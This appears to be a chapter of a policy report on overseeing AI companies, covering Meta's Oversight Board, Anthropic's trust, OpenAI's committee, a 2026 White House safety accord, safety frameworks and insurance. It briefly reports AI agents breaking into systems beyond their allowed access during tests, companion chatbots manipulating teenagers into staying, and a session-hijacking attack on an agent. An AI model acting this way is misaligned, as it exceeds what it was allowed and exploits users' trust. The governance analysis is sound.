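If the maker of a companion app sets up a board to review how its chatbot treats teenagers, the board's independence depends largely on who can appoint and remove its members. If the chief executive can dismiss a member for objecting to the way the chatbot pleads with teenagers, the other members have reason to keep quiet. Funding matters for the same reason. A company that renews the board's budget every year can cut it after an unwelcome decision, but it cannot take back money it has already put into an irrevocable trust.

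The board also needs information from inside the company, because it would never learn from users' complaints alone that the company had tested three farewell messages and kept the one that held teenagers longest. The charter has to specify which of the board's decisions bind the company and which are only advice. It also has to specify who chooses the cases, because a company that chooses them can hold back the ones it least wants to lose. The board committee that companies promised in the White House accord will face the same choices.

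*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) adds that the body should publish its reasons and judge the company by standards the company cannot change when they become inconvenient. Meta's Board uses international human rights law. Anthropic has published a "constitution" of principles for Claude, but Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's objection that the document has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

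Yoshino and Lemos are also members of Meta's Oversight Board, which would like to work with AI companies and addressed an open letter to them in October 2026, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. Their advice is useful, but they are recommending their own institution.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board in 2018, after scandals over hate speech and users' privacy. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It now has 21 members, who serve fixed terms. Meta picked the first co-chairs and helped them pick the first members, but the Board now selects new members itself.

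A user who has appealed to Meta without success can ask the Board to hear the case, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board selects a few, questions Meta, invites public comments and decides whether the post stays up. Meta has agreed in the Board's charter to obey these rulings. The Board usually adds recommendations about the rule or software behind the mistake. Meta may reject these recommendations but must reply publicly within 60 days.

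By the end of 2025, the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner (2026) in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta had implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations. The Board's own staff check this figure against proof that Meta has to supply, but Yoshino and Lemos note that it includes recommendations adopted only in part.

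About 40 decisions a year is very few for a company of this size. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its rules on hateful conduct. The Board therefore has most of its effect through its recommendations. For example, since 2024 Meta has told users which rule it thinks they broke.

The Board also has limited access to information about the company, and acknowledges that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by high-profile users extra reviews before removal, so posts that broke the rules could stay up for weeks or even months. The public found out from a whistleblower. The Board then investigated and made 32 recommendations, and Meta reported that it had cut the time taken for 90% of cross-check reviews by 96%.

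### Building a rule from single cases

Courts worked out what "careless" means by deciding one case after another, and the Board has done something similar with disputed kinds of speech. Meta's rules forbid threats of violence, but people disagree about what counts as a threat. During protests in Iran in 2022, people posted "marg bar Khamenei", which can be translated as "death to Khamenei", the country's supreme leader. The Board ruled that the protesters meant "down with Khamenei". Meta agreed to allow the slogan during the protests, and posts containing it rose by 29% across the Instagram accounts, pages and groups that the Board tracked.

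The Board also restored a Russian poem and posts about politics in Japan and Pakistan that contained figurative threats. But it ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence. In a case about a human rights defender in Peru, it warned that a threat can also be veiled.

Together, these rulings suggest a test that Meta's rule did not contain. Violent language counts as a threat if it could lead to real-world violence, which depends on the words, the context and the speaker's power. A protester shouting at a supreme leader is in a different position from a prime minister addressing the opposition. Meta has since started to review its policy on "calls for death", including those in banter and music.

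Other cases concerned Meta's ban on praising dangerous people and organisations. In 2022 the Board restored a news report that the Taliban planned to reopen schools for girls. It later examined the Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other word. Meta had assumed that the word was praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on its list of dangerous people, but the Board found that it often was not.

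After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Meta's change probably explains part of the increase, but news events can also make people use such a word more, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the new posts praised terrorists.

A board for a companion app could approach emotional manipulation in the same way. It might first allow a chatbot to tell an adult "talk to you tomorrow", then forbid one from telling a 16-year-old that it will suffer if they leave. A third case might be harder, because an adult has asked the chatbot to insist on a French lesson every night, and it complains when the user tries to skip one. To decide that case, the board would have to explain how much weight it gives to the user's age, the chatbot's claim to suffer and the user's own request. The company's designers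 could then use its reasons to predict which new features the board would probably reject.

Case-by-case review works less well for diffuse harms. The Board judges a post that anyone can read, but if a year of pleasant conversations with a companion app leaves someone with fewer friends, no single message is at fault. Users who enjoy the conversations also have no reason to appeal. A board for companion apps would therefore need the right to open cases itself and to examine usage records as well as complaints.

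### When the company rewrites the rules

Meta writes, and can change, the rules that its Oversight Board interprets, whereas a company that loses in court usually cannot repeal the law it broke. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

The announcement took the Board by surprise, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The Board first welcomed Meta's plan to revise fact-checking. In two closely watched cases about anti-transgender rhetoric, a divided Board agreed with Meta that the posts could stay up. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) recounts the Board's sharp criticism of the new policies in April 2025. By then, the policies had been in place for three months.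 Human rights law gave the Board a standard that Meta could not rewrite, but the Board had no power to apply it to a policy before the policy took effect.

Platformer also lists revelations that the Board did not comment on in 2025, including that Meta's policies had allowed its AI chatbots to engage in "sensual" role play with children. The Board's binding power covers users' content, so it could not have ordered Meta to change the chatbots, but it could have objected in public. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, told Platformer that thinking of the Board as a court had held it back, since courts do not comment on events outside their cases.

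The Board has become more willing to speak up since then. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board (2026)). It has also dealt with AI through cases about what users post. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board ordered Meta to take down a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

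Outside assessments are mixed. The legal scholar Douek (2024) credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms but, as the title *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* suggests, is critical of its larger ambition. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, gave it a reluctant C in the interview with Platformer. Klonick thinks it was still worth creating because campaign groups and even governments now have a public procedure for getting a hearing, when before they needed a personal contact at Facebook.

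### Who pays after 2028?

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and later added $150 million. The Board describes these contributions as irrevocable and usable only for its work, so Meta cannot demand its money back after losing a case. But Meta can decline to add more, and Klonick believes this makes members less willing to push back.

In 2024 Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced in May 2026 that a further payment would keep the Board operating through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites a Reuters figure of $13 million for this payment, less than half the earlier yearly minimum. Unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*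 said that Meta might stop funding the Board after 2028 and had been referring fewer cases to it.

There is no public evidence of why Meta made the cuts. They may have been punishment for the Board's criticism in 2025, but Meta is also saving money to build data centres for AI. Whatever the motive, members who know that the next payment depends on Meta have a reason to be cautious, even if nobody threatens them.

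Other clients would make the Board less dependent on Meta, but Tolomia reports that working with AI companies would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and that Meta has not moved forward with those changes. Meta thus controls the Board's main source of income and its chance of finding another. An endowment would solve the problem, but it would need $750 million at the start to pay out $30 million a year from a 4% return.

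### Anthropic's trust

Unlike Meta's Board, which has power over posts, the bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI have power over the company itself. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that this legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it. The company created the trust of that name to address this lack of accountability.

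The trust has five seats, and its members may have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company. It has named Buddy Shah as chair, with the national-security expert Richard Fontaine and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as trustees. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and its appointees became a majority when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board (Anthropic).

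Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that the company's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The trust could still assemble a board majority against the founders. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade their appointees to overrule management, or replace them with people who would, and the model could be released before they managed either.

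Yoshino and Lemos, writing in July before the prospectus came out, also object that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve for only one year, and that shareholders can override the trust in ways few people understand. The short terms would be more worrying if Anthropic alone decided on reappointments. If the trustees decide, a trustee who criticizes the company mainly needs the support of the other trustees, though the founders helped choose the first trustees.

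### OpenAI before and after November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Dismissing a chief executive is about the strongest power an oversight body can have. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the board, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review later attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.

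The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they would have had little left to govern if the staff had left or the investors had taken their money elsewhere. A narrower power, such as the power to postpone a model, might have been easier to use, since employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive. An article in Lawfare reports that almost half of the company's safety researchers left after the change of board. It recommends safety teams that report to the board and that the chief executive cannot directly control.

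OpenAI did create a narrower power. In 2024 it changed the structure of its Safety and Security Committee. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* described the result as an independent body, but pointed out that the members of Meta's Board, by contrast, hold no other position at the company. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The memorandum also gave the committee, which sits within the foundation, authority to require safety changes and to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

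That last power could matter a great deal for undefined harms, because the committee could stop a model over a danger the thresholds don't cover. It is also harder to take away quietly than a power that exists only in company policy, because a public official is party to the agreement.

In ordinary cases, though, a group of staff assesses the risks and Altman or a delegate decides whether to release the model. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. The foundation owns 26% of the business, so a delay that lowers the company's value also makes the foundation poorer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

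Two members of the foundation's board are more detached from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has no seat on the business's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends its meetings without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he is not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining.

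### Are these bodies only for show?

A sceptic can say that a company creates an oversight body to look responsible and obeys it only when doing so requires little sacrifice. The best evidence against this would be a publicly recorded decision that the company carried out despite management's opposition and a substantial loss of money, time or users. The table applies this test to what is publicly known.

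| Decision | Did management oppose it? | Was it costly? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Board reverses Meta on a single post | Meta had decided otherwise | Hardly | Yes |
| Meta's Board recommends changes to cross-check | Meta was free to refuse and accepted many | Some staff time and engineering | Apparently |
| OpenAI's directors dismiss Altman | Altman and most of the staff did | Very | For four days |
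| Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee stops a release | No public example | – | – |

None of these decisions passes the whole test. In 2021, Meta's Oversight Board had a chance to make a decision that would hurt the company, when Meta asked it whether to ban Donald Trump permanently. The Board returned that decision to Meta, although one of its recommendations in the case led to Meta's first protocol for handling crises.

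Because of the Board, people in Iran could post a slogan that Meta used to remove, so "only for show" is still too strong. That criticism is more accurate if it means the Board has never made Meta give up something it badly wanted. OpenAI's old board was not for show either, since directors who only wanted to look responsible would not have dismissed Altman. Their failure supports a different criticism, that staff and investors can defeat a body with full legal authority.

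There is too little information to judge the bodies that now oversee Anthropic and OpenAI. Descriptions of their powers by Stokel-Walker and by Yoshino and Lemos don't mention either body stopping management from doing something. But neither body publishes its decisions, so a veto could have happened in private. A March 2026 article in Just Security criticizes OpenAI's committee for not preventing the company from adding mental-health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee approved the features, asked for changes or never discussed them.

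A strong committee may rarely need its veto, because managers drop plans they expect it to reject, much as Bovens's officials change policies before a critical verdict. But a committee that approves everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI's committee could help people tell them apart by publishing each year how many releases it examined, how many it changed or delayed, and how long the delays lasted. This would reveal few secrets, and it would fit Christiano's own advice that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

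## Do voluntary commitments hold when nothing penalises a breach?

OpenAI put some of its promises about its safety committee into a memorandum with California's attorney general. Most promises by AI companies are not part of any agreement with a public official. Outsiders can still judge a company by these promises, but a company that breaks one may face nothing worse than bad publicity.

### Six companies sign an accord

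On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they were not supposed to.

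The commitments fit on one page. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The September text had no deadlines, but the companies and the White House agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

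| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves open | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended | Which findings should stop a release | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a release | 31 December 2026 |
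| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent assessment of the controls | Who qualifies, what independence means, what the public gets to read | Hire one by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | What follows if they are not | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the auditor finds that it blocks 92%. The filter works as intended, and the auditor has no duty to ask whether letting 8% through is acceptable. If a developer has built nothing to detect emotional dependence, the auditor has no control to test.

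The accord does not rule out controls on manipulation or dependence. Companies promise to monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and any company could add to that list. But almost everyone agrees what the harm would be in the areas the accord names.

### A first step or a substitute for law?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

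The accord's defenders can also argue that the realistic alternative was no common federal expectation at all. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a Congress at an impasse and a president who opposes new federal legislation. Rivals that distrust one another have now signed the same text, so a company that hires an auditor can publicly ask why a competitor has not. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, in which case legislators could copy whatever had worked.

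The strength of this argument depends on whether a law ever follows. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord will become a reason not to legislate rather than a trial run for a law.

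Critics focus on enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Desai's narrower objection is that two developers could both keep the promise to hire an auditor even if one chose a rigorous assessment and the other paid a firm that had helped design the controls.

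The White House is also an awkward forum for holding AI companies to their commitments, which requires being willing to embarrass them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not show that the money bought easy terms, but it could make the White House reluctant to embarrass his company.

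A breach could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for deceiving consumers. A developer that advertised an independent audit it never had would be taking that risk. Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and left out the FTC. It is also much easier to prove that a company has no auditor than to prove that its controls are not "robust".

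The fourth layer is not new to all the signatories either, since OpenAI already had a safety committee. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders do not know whether those warnings reached the committee.

### What the signatories have done since

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now follows the accord. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "inadequate corrective action". They did not name a penalty, and the meeting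 did not cover new laws or rules. One of the vice chairs is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. This could become the most useful product of the accord, because the government would no longer have to wait for companies to disclose incidents in blog posts.

OpenAI was the first to act on the third layer, naming four embedded assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The accord contained none of this, so OpenAI has supplied some of the missing details itself.

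Sam Altman promised employee-level access on 12 September, before the accord existed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord and left out Altman's pledge. A company that has made two promises can ask to be judged by the weaker one, so a modest joint commitment may help it justify retreating from a stronger individual one. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will instead lead to fuller access.

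The December deadlines are an improvement because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, but the wording is still cautious. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January, and the minimum standards due by then are "internal".

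Companies made more promises before the first deadline had passed. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for "responsible development" grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### When a developer writes its own danger thresholds

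Many frontier developers had already made more detailed promises than those in the accord. A *frontier safety framework* is a document in which a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and says what it will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish one, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

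A framework usually works in four steps. The developer chooses a threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on answers and tighter security against theft. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer holds the model back.

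Voluntary commitments have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. No regulator had demanded the safeguards, which cost money and blocked some harmless questions.

Thresholds work better for dangers that a developer can describe and test for than for disputed harms such as persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included persuasion among the four risks it tracked. The company removed it in April 2025, saying that it would deal with the problem through its rules on how people may use its products. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies made opposite decisions about the same kind of harm, and nobody outside had the authority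 to overrule either.

Even Google DeepMind's threshold would probably not cover a companion chatbot that pleads with a 16-year-old not to leave. The threshold is for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. If a company's framework did cover users' dependence on a chatbot, the company would still choose its own threshold, as companies do under ISO/IEC 42001.

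Developers can revise their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would determine the pace of development. It promised regular public reports on risk instead.

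Revising a commitment does not in itself breach it. A threshold set in 2023 may rest on a poor guess about which abilities matter, and a company that could never correct its thresholds would write very cautious commitments. Both companies also published their changes, so critics could compare the versions. But a promise not to cross a threshold matters most when the developer is tempted to cross it, and that is also when the developer decides whether the threshold was set correctly.

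California has since given frameworks some legal force. SB 53, which also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. Each company still writes most of the standard it is judged by, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

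An early dispute shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

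SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to loneliness, however severe or widespread. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

### Tests by government institutes

Governments can supply evidence that does not come from the company. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both test models before release if the developer agrees.

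These tests can be valuable to a company that wants to know about a problem. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with an instruction designed to trick the agent and taken over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI and the government easily agreed on what counted as harm, because neither wanted strangers to get into customers' accounts.

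In November 2023, leading developers voluntarily agreed that governments should test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the British institute do so before release.

An executive order from June 2026 leaves it to developers whether to give US national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the government gets no power to approve or block a launch. If the agencies found something alarming during the review, they could only warn the company.

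Critics also complain that the framework for these reviews is secret. Keeping some test questions confidential makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Secrecy about which models qualify, or what the agencies do with their findings, is harder to justify. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its side of the arrangement.

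Both institutes concentrate on security, and when the British one changed its name, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The British institute has nevertheless produced some of the better evidence on companion chatbots. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that about a third of British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Its researchers also studied posts in an online community about AI companions. During service outages, negative posts surged, and some users described withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety and disturbed sleep.

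People who post about an outage are probably the most attached users, so the study cannot show how common such symptoms are. But the institute did not need the company's permission to run it. A public body with a modest research budget can look for harms that no company has included in its framework.

### How well did companies keep their earlier promises?

The 2026 accord follows eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from seven AI companies in 2023, which nine more companies joined later. In some ways those commitments were broader than the accord. As well as testing models and protecting them from theft, the companies promised to prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and threats to privacy.

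Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

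A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence that a company protected its models. The company may still have protected them well without saying publicly how. But customers and journalists have only public disclosures to rely on, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are keeping a promise in a form that others can verify.

OpenAI scored high in the study, but a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The score covered disclosures about different promises, so the attack does not prove it wrong, though it does suggest that a company can do well on such a rubric by explaining its safety work and still run a dangerous test.

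The wording of a promise affects how easily outsiders can tell whether it has been broken. A promise to "publish a report for every major new model" can be broken on a specific date. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a full account of its safety tests, and 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring them. The company faced no further consequences, but its critics could point to a date. Promises about undefined harms tend to be worded more loosely. A promise to "give priority to research on societal risks", for example, is almost impossible to break, because a company with only two researchers on the subject can still say that it is a priority.

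Independent organisations now grade AI companies regularly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on areas including their frameworks, governance and current harms. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or worse.

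The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which began at Stanford, scores developers on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the two years are not strictly comparable. Still, the scores provide little evidence that companies disclose more as public interest grows.

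Such grades let a buyer or a reporter compare companies quickly, and a company may dislike coming last. But the grades depend on the graders' priorities. A panel that worries mainly about losing control of AI could give a good grade to a developer whose companion app makes teenagers miserable, and a panel of child psychologists might do the reverse.

### Two industries that policed themselves

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to show results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared new laws, and in 1989 their main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling accidents. Every member had to take part. But at first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes,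 and the association did not expel companies that ignored them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic releases that more than 3,000 plants had to report to the federal government, adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and industry. Members tended to pollute more than other companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly.

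King and Lenox suggest that companies with poor records can join such a programme to benefit from its reputation without doing the work it requires. Their study cannot prove that this is why members lagged behind, and Responsible Care also covered matters that toxic releases do not measure. In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also estimated that members did worse, with their plants releasing 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. By 2013 the association had made certification by outside auditors compulsory, but the change came too late for either study to cover.

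Like early Responsible Care, the White House accord has no penalty and no published record of who complies, but it includes outside auditors from the beginning. The largest difference is that King and Lenox had a federal register of toxic releases, while nobody collects comparable figures on AI companies. If the signatories improved more slowly than Microsoft and Amazon, researchers might therefore never find out.

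The American nuclear industry did much better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that operated reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other companies to spend about two weeks inside a plant, watching operators and interviewing managers, and then grades the plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO revealed the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so that those who ran the worst plants had to face their peers.

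The title gives one reason this worked. A second serious accident anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country, so each company had a strong interest in how the others behaved. Many of the engineers also shared a background in the navy's nuclear programme and could recognise a badly run control room.

Still, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Executives elsewhere could see that a company that ignored INPO might face a regulator with the power to shut down its reactors.

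Reactors became safer by several measures in the years after INPO began work. The regulator tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO also kept its reports confidential. This made it easier for plants to be frank, but the public, including people living nearby, could not read the reports or join the chief executives in holding plants to account.

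One AI developer's failure can affect the others. After a scandal over one companion app, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. A catastrophe traced to one developer's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, which gives the signatories a reason to monitor how the others handle the risks of biological weapons and hacking. They have far less reason to police a slow increase in loneliness, because it would not produce a single event that made the news. Experienced engineers from Google and Meta would also find it harder to agree on how many hours with a chatbot are healthy than nuclear engineers did to agree that an operator should be awake.

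No federal agency can shut down a frontier developer for ignoring its auditor, and the Super Intelligence Force has so far given only a warning.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

Companies that police one another risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. On 18 September 2026, 11 days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

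The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed. Executives can make the same argument in public without having agreed to anything, and a company can decide on its own to delay a model. But good intentions are a weak defence if an agreement exists. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because antitrust law assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. A president's signature on an accord does not create an exception.

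This means the most useful promises carry the most legal risk. Companies can usually agree lawfully on a common way to test for hacking ability, and the accord's regular meetings could produce one. An agreement not to train a larger model before June would look much more like a cartel. Yet companies hesitate to delay training alone, as Anthropic's explanation for weakening its framework shows.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said the work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies could use safety talks to keep out smaller rivals or to avoid competing on price.

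The same problem could arise with companion apps. If one company stops its chatbot from pleading with users who try to leave, it may lose some of them to a competitor whose chatbot still does. The companies could agree to end the practice, and a court might well accept this as a reasonable safety standard, but their lawyers would worry that an agreement between competitors could breach antitrust law. A legislature could forbid the practice for all of them, and no company would need to ask what its competitors planned to do.

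## Can insurers and customers demand what the law does not?

An insurer can require every companion app company it covers to stop its app from pleading with users who try to leave, without the companies having to agree among themselves. A large customer can write the same condition into its purchase contracts. Both have influence because the companies want cover or a sale.

### How an insurer governs

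Suppose the maker of a companion app applies for liability insurance, which pays damages and legal costs when others make claims against the company. Before quoting a price, the insurer can ask how the app checks ages and hire testers to pose as 15-year-olds. It can require a safeguard, such as passing conversations about suicide to a trained person. It can charge a safer company less, make the company pay the first $1 million of any claim, or refuse to cover it. If a family later sues and the insurer finds that the company had switched the safeguard off, the insurer may decline to pay.

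Insurers need these tools partly because insurance can make a company careless. A company that expects someone else to pay for its lawsuits has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, as Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

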